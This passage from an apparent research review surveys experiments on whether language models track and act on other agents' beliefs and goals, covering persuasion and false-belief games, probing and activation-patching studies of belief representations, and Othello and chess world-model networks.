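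High scores on recognising beliefs may overstate models' ability to do so. In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) asked models to list every relevant belief in a story instead of answering one question. In their example, Alice moves a ball after Bob leaves. A model correctly says that Bob will look in the old place, but wrongly lists that Bob believes Alice thinks the ball is in the new one. The best model scored 61.6% on a measure that penalises both missing and incorrect beliefs. Another language model wrote the reference lists, so some of the shortfall may be disagreement between models. The researchers chose that model by checking it against human annotations of 21 stories.

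### Acting on what somebody else knows

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) uses a game in which the player must choose an action without a question pointing out which belief matters. The player, a teammate and two opponents are in a room where objects move between containers and people come and go. At the end, one of them must name what is in a certain container, and a correct answer earns that person's team a point. Before that, the player may tell someone something or ask someone a question, either of which carries a half-point penalty, or pass without penalty. If the teammate has to answer but left before the ball was swapped for a banana, the player should tell them about the swap. If the teammate saw the swap, the player should keep quiet. If an opponent has to answer, the player should keep quiet or perhaps lie.

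Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. When models had to choose immediately, without written reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. The most recent ones matched or beat the ten human players on every task that depended on other people's knowledge or intentions. Accuracy on these immediate choices fell when a scenario included extra changes in what somebody knew or believed, but extra events that changed nobody's beliefs had little effect. This fits with the models tracking beliefs, because a model matching the general look of a scenario should also have trouble with irrelevant events.

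The same models failed when they were the player with outdated information. When told that they had left the room while others stayed behind, they should have asked their teammate what was in the container. Without written reasoning, no model did notably better than chance at recognising when it needed to ask. People did about equally well on both kinds of task. A general model of agents should apply to "you" as well as "B", so the models' failure fits partial abilities better than a general model. With written reasoning, several recent models reached the human level on this task too.

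In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual false-belief task by giving models a belief to create in a character. The models had to plan several actions, and could move objects and send characters from room to room. For example, to make Liam wrongly believe that Ava is in the break room, a model can bring both of them there, send Liam out and then move Ava to another room. Some goals involved beliefs about beliefs, and some required creating up to three beliefs. Six models and 40 people attempted 600 tasks, with each person doing 15.

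GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to outperform the people. The people and the models all succeeded more often at creating true beliefs than false ones, since a false belief requires hiding something. For each task, Slater and colleagues also wrote a story in which the goal had already been achieved and asked the models questions about it. The table shows how often four of the models succeeded on the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs.

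| Model | Created the beliefs by acting | Answered every question about them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 84% |

Three of the models could describe the beliefs far more often than they could create them. GPT-5 did both about equally well, but often on different tasks. It failed 102 tasks as questions and 90 as actions, but only 28 in both forms. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, it would have failed about 21 in both. Stating beliefs and acting on them therefore seem to be largely separate abilities, even in a model that is good at both.

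These tasks require a model of how events produce beliefs, but not of how beliefs and goals produce actions, because the characters have no goals and go wherever the language model sends them. It would be enough to track who was in the room for each event. Slater and colleagues also found that GPT-5's success varied more than people's across five settings, such as a hospital and a wedding, and suggest that it may rely more on associations between words. The spread was about 5 percentage points for GPT-5 and 1 for people. With only 120 tasks per setting, chance alone could produce a spread of up to about 4 points, so this is weak evidence.

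### Persuading someone whose beliefs are hidden

What will persuade someone depends on what they want as well as what they know. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) study "planning theory of mind", the ability to use a causal understanding of other minds to plan how to change them. In their game, the persuader wants a target to choose proposal A over B and C. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI systems, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five.

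Telling the target everything doesn't work. Suppose the target favours C and likes safety, speed and trust. Learning that A increases speed and that C reduces safety will make the target switch to A. If the persuader also mentions that B increases both speed and trust, the target will choose B. To get the target to choose A, the persuader has to reveal only the first two facts. In half the games, the persuader can see what the target knows and values. In the rest, the persuader has to ask.

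Moore and colleagues had people and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, try to persuade three kinds of target. The first was a bot that always picked the best proposal given what it knew, answered questions truthfully and volunteered no information. The second was people who had to act on values that the researchers assigned to them, and the third was people with their own values.

| Target | Persuader | Success when the target's mind was hidden | Success when it was revealed |
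|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Rational bot | People | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |

Against the bot whose mental states were hidden, o3 did no better than random disclosure, which the researchers put at 10%. On average, o3 asked 4.7 questions about those states and revealed 5.3 facts per game, while people asked 6.1 and revealed 2.5. Moore and colleagues infer that people use a causal model of the target, and that o3 uses learned associations between mental states and behaviour.

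The results when the target's mind was revealed make this reading doubtful. To succeed, o3 had to work out which facts would change the target's choice, given its values and what it didn't know, and o3 succeeded almost three times as often as people. This is close to what a forward model does. A more modest conclusion is that o3 could recompute a choice from beliefs and goals it was given, but didn't find them out before acting. Moore and colleagues accept that weak planning, poor memory for what o3 had already learned, or a poor fit with an uncooperative bot could also explain the failure.

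The games with human targets show why success at persuasion is poor evidence of an agent model. In the games with assigned values and hidden minds, o3 persuaded 51% of its targets, but given the same facts, the bot would have chosen o3's proposal in only 2% of those games. People volunteer what they care about, and they may go along with the persuader when two options look equally good. The targets still chose sensibly, almost never doing worse than the bot would have. o3's 94% success rate with people who had their own values comes from only 18 games.

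### Separating beliefs from habits in repeated games

Researchers can try to work out how a player is deciding from the long series of choices in a repeated game. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, with 2,099 runs of language models and 251 people. In their inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does better by working when an inspection is likely and by shirking when it isn't. Each model or person played the employee for 150 rounds against a computer program.

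A player could get by on reward learning, which ignores the employer altogether. After each round, the player adjusts the value V of the chosen action towards the reward R that it brought:

V ← V + η(R − V),

where η is the learning rate. A player with first-order beliefs instead estimates the probability q that the employer won't inspect, and updates it from what the employer just did:

q ← q + η(P − q),

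where P is 1 if the employer didn't inspect and 0 otherwise. A player with second-order beliefs also considers what the employer expects. An employee who has just worked will lead the employer to expect more work, which makes an inspection less likely. This adds a term to the update:

q ← q + η(P − q) + κ(W − w),

where W is 1 if the employee worked and 0 otherwise, w is the employer's presumed estimate of the chance of work, and κ is the weight of this consideration. When κ is 0, only first-order beliefs remain.

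With η = 0.3, κ = 0.1 and a starting q of 0.5, the researchers' equations give w = 0.2. If the employer doesn't inspect, the first-order player raises q to 0.65 after either working or shirking. The second-order player raises it to 0.73 after working and 0.63 after shirking. If choices are moderately random, these estimates lead to different chances of working in the next round.

| The employee's last choice (no inspection) | First-order beliefs | Second-order beliefs |
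|---|---|---|
| Worked | 29% | 20% |
| Shirked | 29% | 31% |

It takes many rounds to tell the players apart. Sohail and colleagues fitted each set of equations to some of the choices and compared how well each set predicted the rest. The second-order equations did best for people and for GPT-5, a reasoning model. The reward-learning equations did best for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek under an ordinary prompt. When the prompt asked for a prediction of the employer's choice before each move, the second-order equations did best for GPT-4.1 and the first-order equations did best for DeepSeek. With that prompt, GPT-4.1 earned about as much as people did. As with the mouldy chips, a prompt that directed attention to the other person improved the result.

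The researchers also used a version of rock-paper-scissors with three computer opponents. The simplest played according to its own past choices, the next predicted and countered that kind of play, and the most sophisticated reasoned one step further. Each run of GPT-5 faced one opponent for 40 rounds without being told which. GPT-5 earned more than people did against all three, and did better as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. According to a fitted model that estimates a player's changing beliefs about the opponent, GPT-5 usually reasoned one step deeper than whichever opponent it faced. People did this reliably only against the simplest opponent.

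### What a good fit leaves open

The best-fitting equations are only the best of those that the researchers tried, so Sohail and colleagues simulated the inspection game with the fitted equations to see whether they reproduced the players' behavior. Reward learning had fitted DeepSeek best under the ordinary prompt, but a simulated reward learner worked in 66% of rounds, while DeepSeek shirked nearly every time and worked in only 1.4%. The second-order equations reproduced how often GPT-5 worked and what it earned, but they switched between working and shirking in 43% of rounds, compared with 53% for GPT-5. For people, they reproduced all three figures.

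When Gemini 2.0 Flash was prompted to predict the employer's move, the second-order equations fitted its choices best, yet its stated predictions were right less often than a coin toss would be. Equations that include a term for the employer's expectations can evidently fit the choices of a player that predicts the employer's moves poorly.

GPT-5 may have succeeded at rock-paper-scissors without representing anybody's beliefs. Each computer opponent chose its moves by a fixed procedure from the history of play, with some randomness, so a player that was good at finding patterns in sequences could learn to predict them. GPT-5 also had the last ten rounds in its prompt and as much time as it needed, while people had three seconds and had to rely on memory. Players who adapted more often, according to the fitted model, didn't score significantly higher, which is surprising if adapting was the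 reason for their success.

Sohail and colleagues accept that they can't identify the mechanism from choices alone, particularly in models whose internal activity outsiders can't examine. An experimenter could narrow the possibilities by announcing halfway through the game that the employer can no longer see what the employee does. A player that had been reasoning about the employer's expectations should stop taking its own last move into account in the next round, whereas one that relied on patterns in earlier rounds would need several more rounds to adjust.

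## How models track a character's beliefs internally

If a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, outside researchers can examine the model's internal activity to look for the mechanism behind its answers. If the model tracks what a character believes, this activity should differ between stories where the character sees a change and stories where the character misses it. Researchers have found such differences in many models, but it has been harder to show that the models' answers depend on them.

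### Reading a character's belief

Early experiments of this kind concerned objects. In one from 2021, which Andreas describes, Belinda Li and colleagues had a model read texts about beakers. They edited the activity that encoded whether a beaker was full, and the model then wrote actions that fit the edited state. Andreas warns that such representations may not be able to hold complex beliefs, such as beliefs about what is possible.

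In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for representations of characters' beliefs inside a language model. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers added a statement about which milk the pitcher contains and gave the text to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small post-trained model. They then trained probes on the model's internal activity to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor would think it was true.

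The probes read from attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Many heads encoded whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads predicted what Noor would think no better than chance, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time.

Surface features do not easily explain this result. Noor would accept a statement that names almond milk if she saw the swap, or one that names oat milk if she missed it. A linear probe that had only two facts, whether she saw the swap and which milk the statement names, could get at most three of the four combinations right, which is 75% if they are equally common. Heads from which a probe gets more than 80% right have therefore probably already combined the two facts. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports a similar result for attention heads in a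 model that processes video.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a finding by Bortoletto and colleagues that a model's representation of other people's beliefs shifts with the wording of the prompt, while its representation of the view of someone who knows everything stays much the same. The model may still keep track of Noor's belief when the wording changes, but encode it in a different direction of its activity, where a probe trained on the original wording could miss it.

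### Why decoding a belief doesn't show that the model uses it

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains that probing gives only an upper bound on the information a model could use. For example, some of Mistral-7B's attention heads encoded the correct answer about what a character believed, but when Zhu and colleagues asked the model to choose between two answers, it was right in only 33% of false-belief stories, which is worse than guessing.

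To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers shifted the activity of the most informative attention heads in the direction that represented "the character believes this, but it isn't true". They found this direction using questions about beliefs, then also applied it unchanged to questions about what the character would do. The table shows accuracy before and after the shift.

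| Question and story | Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, character missed the change | 33% → 66% | 47% → 74% |
| Belief, character saw the change | 95% → 85% | 73% → 63% |
| Belief, both versions right | 31% → 58% | 37% → 38% |
| Action, character missed the change | 30% → 40% | 48% → 57% |
| Action, character saw the change | 92% → 90% | 77% → 75% |
| Action, both versions right | 26% → 33% | 31% → 37% |

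Shifting the heads in a random direction had little effect on Mistral. The row for both versions matters most, because a model that simply answers "false belief" more often will gain on one version and lose on the other. DeepSeek showed roughly this pattern on questions about belief. Mistral improved on both versions together, as if it contained the relevant information but weighted the facts too heavily.

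The results for actions are more direct evidence about agent models. A direction found with questions about what Noor *thinks* also improved predictions of what she will *do*, so the two kinds of question have something in common. But the effect was small, and Mistral still got 60% of the action questions wrong when the character had missed the change.

A probe can read information from one part of a model's activity while the model relies on another part to answer. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." In one model, a probe of the activity at the colour word could distinguish believed colours from real ones with 100% accuracy. The researchers then located the part of that activity that controls the answer and replaced it with the same part from a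 text with a different colour. When they located the part using only questions about Anna's belief, replacing it was still about nine-tenths as effective at changing answers about reality. That part encoded the colour but not whether it was believed or real.

Activity at the end of the question did separate belief from reality. Steele and colleagues took a small part of this activity from a text about someone's belief about a different object of a different colour, and inserted it into a question that the model would normally answer with the cup's real colour. The answer always changed to blue, the colour Anna believed the cup was, and not to the colour in the other text. The inserted activity therefore determined whether the model reported Anna's belief or the real colour, but did not supply the colour itself. When they removed the matching part of the activity from OLMo-2-7B, the model's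 accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to zero.

These were base models with a few worked examples in the prompt, so a model doesn't need post-training to distinguish a stated belief from reality. But the texts stated Anna's belief outright, and nobody asked the models what she would do.

### A two-character story, step by step

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how a model gets from a story to an answer. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither can see what the other does. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains.

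Prakash and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B-Instruct solves this with a mechanism they call a lookback. The model makes two copies of a label. One stays beside the information, and the other goes to the place where the model will need that information. The model later matches the copies to retrieve the information, much as a cloakroom attendant matches two halves of a numbered ticket to find a coat. In computing terms, the copy beside the information is an address and the other copy is a pointer.

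First, the network gives every character, container and drink an ordering label, which records whether it came first or second among things of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are "first", and Carla, the cup and the coffee are "second". These labels appear at the words for the characters and containers in layers 20 to 34 of the network's 80.

The network then binds each drink to its character and container. It copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the word "coffee", alongside the drink's own label, and does the same for Bob, the bottle and the beer. By layers 33 to 38, the activity at each drink's word records who put the drink where.

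After reading the question, the model copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the final token. Attention matches them with the labels at "coffee" and retrieves the drink's label, "second". The final token holds this label, but not yet the word, from about layer 34 to layer 52. Between layers 52 and 56, another lookback uses the label to fetch the word "coffee", which the model gives as its answer.

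### The swap that produces a third drink

Prakash and colleagues tested whether the network holds a label before it holds a drink. They used a second story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, and Bob comes second. The question is the same, but the right answer is now "tea", the first drink. They ran the model on both stories, copied its activity at the final token from the second run into the first, and checked whether the first run's answer, "coffee", changed.

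| Layers from which they copied the activity | What the activity would contain | Answer to the first story |
|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | The label "first" | Beer |
| After 56 | The word "tea" | Tea |

Beer isn't the right answer to either story, but it is the first drink in the original story. A label that means "the first drink" in the copied activity therefore explains the result. If the copied activity had contained the drink itself, the model would have answered "tea", and if it had contained nothing relevant, the model would still have answered "coffee".

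Associations between words don't easily explain this, because nothing in the wording connects Carla with beer, and the second story doesn't mention beer. The researchers used 80 pairs of stories with varied names, containers and drinks, all of which the model had already answered correctly.

Another experiment tested whether the two copies of each ordering label have to match. The researchers swapped the labels at the characters and containers. This had little effect when the rest of the network could adjust, because both copies of each label changed together. When the researchers held the activity at the drinks fixed, only one copy changed, and the model gave the other drink.

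### When one character can see the other

If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model should now answer "coffee" instead of "unknown" when asked what Bob believes the cup contains. Prakash and colleagues found that the model assigns a separate label to the sentence saying Bob can observe Carla. One copy of the label stays with that sentence and another goes to later tokens, where a third lookback uses it to retrieve information about Carla. That information is probably Carla's ordering label, but the experiments don't establish this.

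The evidence again comes from copying activity between stories. The researchers copied the activity at the sentence about whether Bob can see Carla from a story in which he can into one in which he can't. This changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink, but only at layers 10 to 23. Copying the activity at the question instead worked only after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither change was enough alone, but making both together was. This is what one would expect if the two copies of the label have to match during those layers.

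The same mechanism operates in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. It counts against the idea that these models only repeat answers to familiar stories, because labels work for any names and drinks. But the evidence for an agent model is limited. The prompt stated that a character forms a belief only by acting or by observing an action, so the models didn't have to supply this principle themselves. With three characters, all three models could say what each character believed when nobody could see anyone else, but none could do so consistently when some characters could see others.

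In the stories that Zhu and colleagues had used, Llama-3-70B-Instruct appeared to go through similar steps, but the labels were in different parts of its activity. A model could therefore have learned the same procedure separately for different kinds of text, and may not have learned it for all of them.

Post-training seems to matter too. The table shows how accurately some smaller models answered Prakash and colleagues' questions.

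| Model | Neither character can see the other | The story says who can see whom |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, post-trained | 95% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 87% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, post-trained | 96% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 45% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, post-trained | 72% | 31% |

These figures probably understate what models learn from next-token prediction. The prompt began with six instructions, including one to answer "unknown" when a character has no belief, and base models are bad at following instructions. Even so, the larger Qwen base model got 87% right in the simpler condition.

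### Beliefs, photographs and Python

Telling an earlier state from the current one is useful in many texts that have nothing to do with minds. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) tested whether a model uses the same mechanisms for those texts as for stories about beliefs. In one story, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and plans to come back to it. After she drives out of sight, the owner moves the truck to Juniper Lane, and the model is asked where Alice would go to find it. In the version that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, somebody photographs the truck before it moves, and the model is asked where the truck is in the photograph.

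Their third version is Python code. The line `b = a.copy()` makes `b a separate copy of the list `a`, so `b` keeps its old contents when the program changes `a`. The line `b = a` gives the original list a second name, so `b` changes too. The copy is like Alice's belief after she leaves, or a photograph taken before the move, while the second name is like the belief of someone who keeps watching.

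Sahin and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They took pairs of matched prompts, replaced one attention head's output in the first prompt with its output in the second, and measured how much the model's answer changed. They did this for all 1,920 heads to get a profile of which ones affect the answer. Some pairs differed in whether the character's belief was out of date but had the same correct answer. Other pairs had different correct answers, but the belief was out of date in both prompts or in neither.

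Attention heads in layers 29 to 35 had the largest effects when the paired prompts differed in whether the character's belief matched reality, and heads in layers 36 to 46 when they differed in the answer. The two patterns of effects were only weakly correlated (0.21). When the prompts differed in both respects, the sum of the two patterns predicted the combined pattern almost perfectly (0.98). So the network first detects a mismatch and then retrieves an answer, in two largely separate steps. Gemma-2-27B-it, a Google model, showed the same division.

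The profiles for detecting a mismatch were similar across all three topics, with correlations of 0.90 between beliefs and code, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.76 between beliefs and photographs. The profile for belief stories was closer to the one for Python code than to the one for photograph stories, even though both sets of stories share characters and streets. This makes it unlikely that the heads respond mainly to the vocabulary or plot of false-belief stories.

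Similar profiles show that the same heads are involved, but they could still carry different signals for different subjects. To check, the researchers chose 22 of the heads that detect outdated beliefs and measured how their average output changes when a belief, photograph or copied list goes out of date. They then added each change to prompts on all three subjects. The table gives each change's effect on the answer as a percentage of the effect of the change measured on the prompt's own subject.

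| Prompts | Change measured on beliefs | Change measured on photographs | Change measured on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

A signal taken from photographs moved answers about Alice slightly more than one taken from beliefs. But the signal from code had less than a quarter of the full effect on photographs, even though the two had very similar profiles. The same heads evidently carry partly different information for each subject, so some of that information may be specific to beliefs.

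The mismatch signal seems to affect the answer by changing what the later heads attend to. When Alice's belief was out of date, those heads attended mostly to the words "Elm Avenue". When the researchers removed the signal, the heads attended mostly to "Juniper Lane" instead. Adding the signal to stories in which Alice had seen the move had the opposite effect. But the outdated location was also mentioned first in every story, so the signal might simply have meant "use the first location". In the Python programs, which separated these possibilities, the signal matched whether the program had made a copy, not the position of the answer.

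Sahin and colleagues suggest that this signal and the lookback are parts of one process. The signal would select the old or the current value, and the model would then find the right word by matching labels. This remains a hypothesis because their stories offered only two locations, so a general push towards one of them would produce much the same results.

A second study by the team that tested Anna's cup also points to a shared mechanism. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) gave small models texts in which an object has one colour in reality and another in a belief, a painting, the past or a hypothetical situation. It found a part of each model's internal activity that controlled which colour the model gave for one of these contexts, then tested whether the same part controlled the answer in the others. On a scale where 0 is the effect of a random part and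 1 is full control, it scored between 0.71 and 0.89, depending on the model, and beliefs did not stand out from the other contexts.

### The comparison with the human brain

People may track beliefs differently. Sahin and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies in which the right temporoparietal junction, a region towards the back of the brain above the ear, responds much more to stories about false beliefs than to matched stories about outdated photographs, maps or signs. Its activity also reflects what a person believes, whether or not the belief is true. Researchers usually interpret this as evidence that people have a specialised system for reasoning about minds. The attention heads in Qwen show almost the reverse pattern, responding to whether a representation is out of date, regardless of its kind.

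The contrast isn't entirely clear. Sahin and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have questioned the human result, including in a study of whether the photograph comparison tests theory of mind or working memory. The methods also differ, since brain imaging records which regions are more active, while replacing a head's output tests what that head causes. Qwen could also have a part that responds only to beliefs among the components that the researchers didn't examine.

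### Whether general machinery counts against an agent model

A sceptic can point out that a photograph doesn't want anything or go anywhere, so machinery that treats Alice like a photograph can't be what turns beliefs and goals into actions. As in most false-belief tests, Alice only wants to find something, so the answer to where she would go is the location in her outdated record.

Beliefs also differ from photographs because a person who comes back and looks around will update them. The reasoning models that de Haan and colleagues tested answered as if Adu's belief about the flower stayed fixed after he left the room, as a photograph would. Using the same machinery for beliefs and photographs might cause this kind of error, though that is a guess, since these were different models. Sahin and colleagues didn't test beliefs that change more than once.

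A defender can reply that a mechanism counts as an agent model because of what it computes, even if its parts have other uses. The formula for the clerk requires a place to store the clerk's own estimate of the chance of detection, separate from the true chance, but it would work just as well if that place sometimes stored the contents of a photograph. Training should even favour shared parts, because far more examples reinforce a mechanism that lowers the loss on stories, captions and code than one that only handles beliefs.

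The defender's argument seems right about the machinery researchers have found so far. A forward model has to be able to represent a false belief, and general machinery can do that. This machinery also counts heavily against the claim that models pass these tests by recalling Sally and Anne, because a memorized story wouldn't help a model keep track of a copied Python list. But the sceptic is right that representing a belief is only the first step. No one has yet shown that the same machinery feeds into a computation that weighs the belief against a goal or a cost. For now, the evidence best fits the intermediate view that language models assemble partial models of agents from reusable parts.

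One result suggests that information may not pass from one part of a model's internal activity to the next. In their study of paintings and hypotheticals, Steele and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5-3B a sorting rule, under which blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. When they changed the part of the activity that controls which colour the model reports, the reported colour changed every time, but the recipient never did. A different part controlled the recipient. In another model, Falcon3-3B, the separation was weaker, and changing the reported colour also changed the recipient about half the time.

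If beliefs work the same way, a model could correctly report that Mary doesn't know about the mouldy chips and still predict that she will complain, the pattern Gu and colleagues found. The experiment used very small models and real colours rather than beliefs, so it shows only that such a gap is possible.

All of this evidence comes from models released in 2024 or earlier, because outsiders need the weights to run these experiments. The stories are also simple, usually involving two characters and a single change. Sahin and colleagues used only three story templates and haven't tried their interventions on more varied stories, such as those in ExploreToM. Newer models may have better internal mechanisms for tracking beliefs, or may rely more on written reasoning, which none of these experiments examined.

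### What characters want

Researchers have studied how models represent characters' goals much less than how they represent characters' beliefs. Sahin and colleagues list desires and intentions among the things they didn't test. The most direct attempt to study goals is *CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026), which used dialogues in which two people negotiate over food, water and firewood. Li and colleagues took the activity of one layer as a model read a dialogue, inserted it into a second copy of the model, and asked that copy how much each person wanted each item.

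The second copy's accuracy was low. It identified desires about 41% of the time, beliefs 28% and intentions 21% from the best layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Accuracy was higher but uneven for dialogues in which one person tries to persuade another. For the persuader's desires, accuracy at the best layer was 95% in Qwen and 53% in Llama.

Li and colleagues found that accuracy was usually highest in the first few layers and concluded that models encode mental states there. A simpler explanation is that activity in those layers still contains most of the words. The second copy is a full language model, so it could recover the dialogue from this activity and infer the desires itself. A linear probe is much less capable of such inference, which makes the results of Zhu and colleagues easier to interpret.

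Li and colleagues give an example in which a model identifies what the other person in a negotiation wants but doesn't act on it. The model correctly answers that the person wants firewood when asked directly, but offers water when told only to continue the negotiation. It makes a sensible offer when the prompt tells it to consider what the other person is thinking. The researchers then trained the early layers to make mental states easier to read, and report that this improved the dialogues. But the training used correct answers about beliefs, desires and intentions, so the improvement is weak evidence of what the models had learned from text alone.

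*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes training linear probes to read opponents' strategies, private cards and hidden roles from a model's internal activity. A hidden role is closer to a goal than a truck's location is, because it often determines what a player is trying to achieve. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) concerns a model's own plans. In a navigation task with four possible moves, probes predicted GPT-OSS-20B's next move with up to 66% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. A model may represent a character's plans differently from its own.

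Researchers could use the methods that worked for beliefs to test whether a model's computation also uses a character's goals. Suppose the truck has moved from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane, and Alice, who has to drive down one of these streets, wants either to find the truck or to avoid its owner.

| Alice's goal | She missed the move | She saw the move |
|---|---|---|
| Find the truck | Elm Avenue | Juniper Lane |
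| Avoid the owner | Juniper Lane | Elm Avenue |

An experimenter could take the story in which Alice saw the move and wants to avoid the owner, and add the signal that her belief is out of date. If the signal only directs attention to the old location, the model will still answer "Elm Avenue". If the signal feeds into a forward model, the answer should change to "Juniper Lane", because Alice would now expect to meet the owner on Elm Avenue. Swapping activity between stories with different goals could then show where the model represents what Alice wants, because swapping the activity that represents her goal would change where she goes without changing where she thinks the truck is.

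## What models trained on games and orbits learn

Researchers know the rules of a board game, the layout of a street map and the laws of a planet's orbit. They can train a small network from scratch on sequences generated from these, then check whether it has recovered the underlying process or only patterns in the sequences. They can't check what a language model has learned about people in the same way, because nobody has a complete and correct model of people to compare it with.

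### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, capturing lines of the opponent's discs by trapping them between two of their own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on 20 million games made up of random legal moves. The network saw only lists of moves, such as "C4", and learned to predict the next one. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. There are four possible opening moves, and when the researchers removed all games that began with a particular one of them from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network can't have been reciting memorized games.

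Their best probe identified the state of the board's squares from the network's activity with 98.3% accuracy, compared with about 74% for an untrained network. When they edited the activity to change a disc's colour, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player who moves next. A linear probe was 99.6% accurate with these labels, but about 75% with "black" and "white". Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the board's layout.

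Researchers who later analyzed the network found that it works out the board using many rules that each cover a small part of it. It doesn't replay the game, which can last 60 moves, while the network has only eight layers. According to one rule, if somebody plays A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This is sometimes wrong, and rules in later layers then correct it. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the network often computes the legal moves before it has worked out the whole board, perhaps because most of the few empty squares are legal by then.

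These local rules are compatible with a world model, since together they produce an accurate board, and editing that board changes the predicted moves correctly. But a rule learned separately for one corner may fail if captures there were rare in training, whereas a general procedure for capturing discs would work equally well everywhere. A language model could similarly learn separate rules for unwatched clerks and guilty clerks, and make wrong predictions about a clerk who is both.

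### Chess, and how well the players play

Random moves have no purpose, so the Othello network had nothing to learn about players. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two networks on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The networks read each game one character at a time in ordinary chess notation ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3") and predicted the next character. The larger network, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Karvonen checked 100 of its games, and by the tenth turn each one differed from every game in the training data.

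Probes identified what was on each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network. To test whether the network uses this internal board, Karvonen deleted a piece that the network was about to move from the internal board, leaving the written record of the game unchanged. After the deletion, 92.0% of the network's moves were legal on a board that lacked the piece, compared with 40.5% without the deletion. The edit also blurred the positions of other pieces.

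The network also learned something about the players' skill. The game records didn't include ratings, but a probe of the trained network could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. A probe of an untrained network reached 69.3%, presumably because strong and weak players move differently and even random processing preserves much of the record of moves. The difference of 21 percentage points is therefore better evidence of what training added than the 90.5% accuracy alone.

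Karvonen then averaged the network's activity separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and subtracted the weak players' average from the strong players' average. The result is a direction in the network's activity that corresponds to skill. The table shows how often the network beat the weakest setting of Stockfish, a chess program, when Karvonen added or subtracted this direction.

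| Start of the game | No change | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard board | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

After 20 random moves the network plays badly, though it evidently can play better. Karvonen's explanation is that it predicts what these players would do next, and players who have just made 20 random moves look very weak. Averaging over possible authors would produce the same behavior, since nearly all the weight would fall on weak ones. The skill probe supports this explanation, classifying 99.4% of 4,000 such games as played by weak players.

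That figure alone is not very strong evidence, because the probe had to choose between "weak" and "strong" for games unlike any it was trained on. The change in win rate is better evidence, because the skill direction came from ordinary games between people and still improved play after random moves. It recovered half of the drop in win rate from 69.6% to 16.7%. The rest of the drop may have occurred because the positions were unfamiliar or because the random moves left the network's side worse off.

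An estimate of skill is much less than a model of a player's beliefs and goals. Skill at chess corresponds roughly to κ, the noise in the formula for the clerk. The rest of the formula hardly varies in chess, because nearly everyone wants to win and both players see the whole board, so nobody has a false belief about where a piece is. The network could treat skill as a fixed property of the text, like a writer's style, without deriving any move from what the player wants. It would probably underestimate the skill of an expert who was deliberately losing to a child. A researcher could test whether the network learns more than this by mixing in games whose players try to lose all their pieces, and checking whether one estimate of skill improves play towards both goals.

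### Taxi routes and impossible streets

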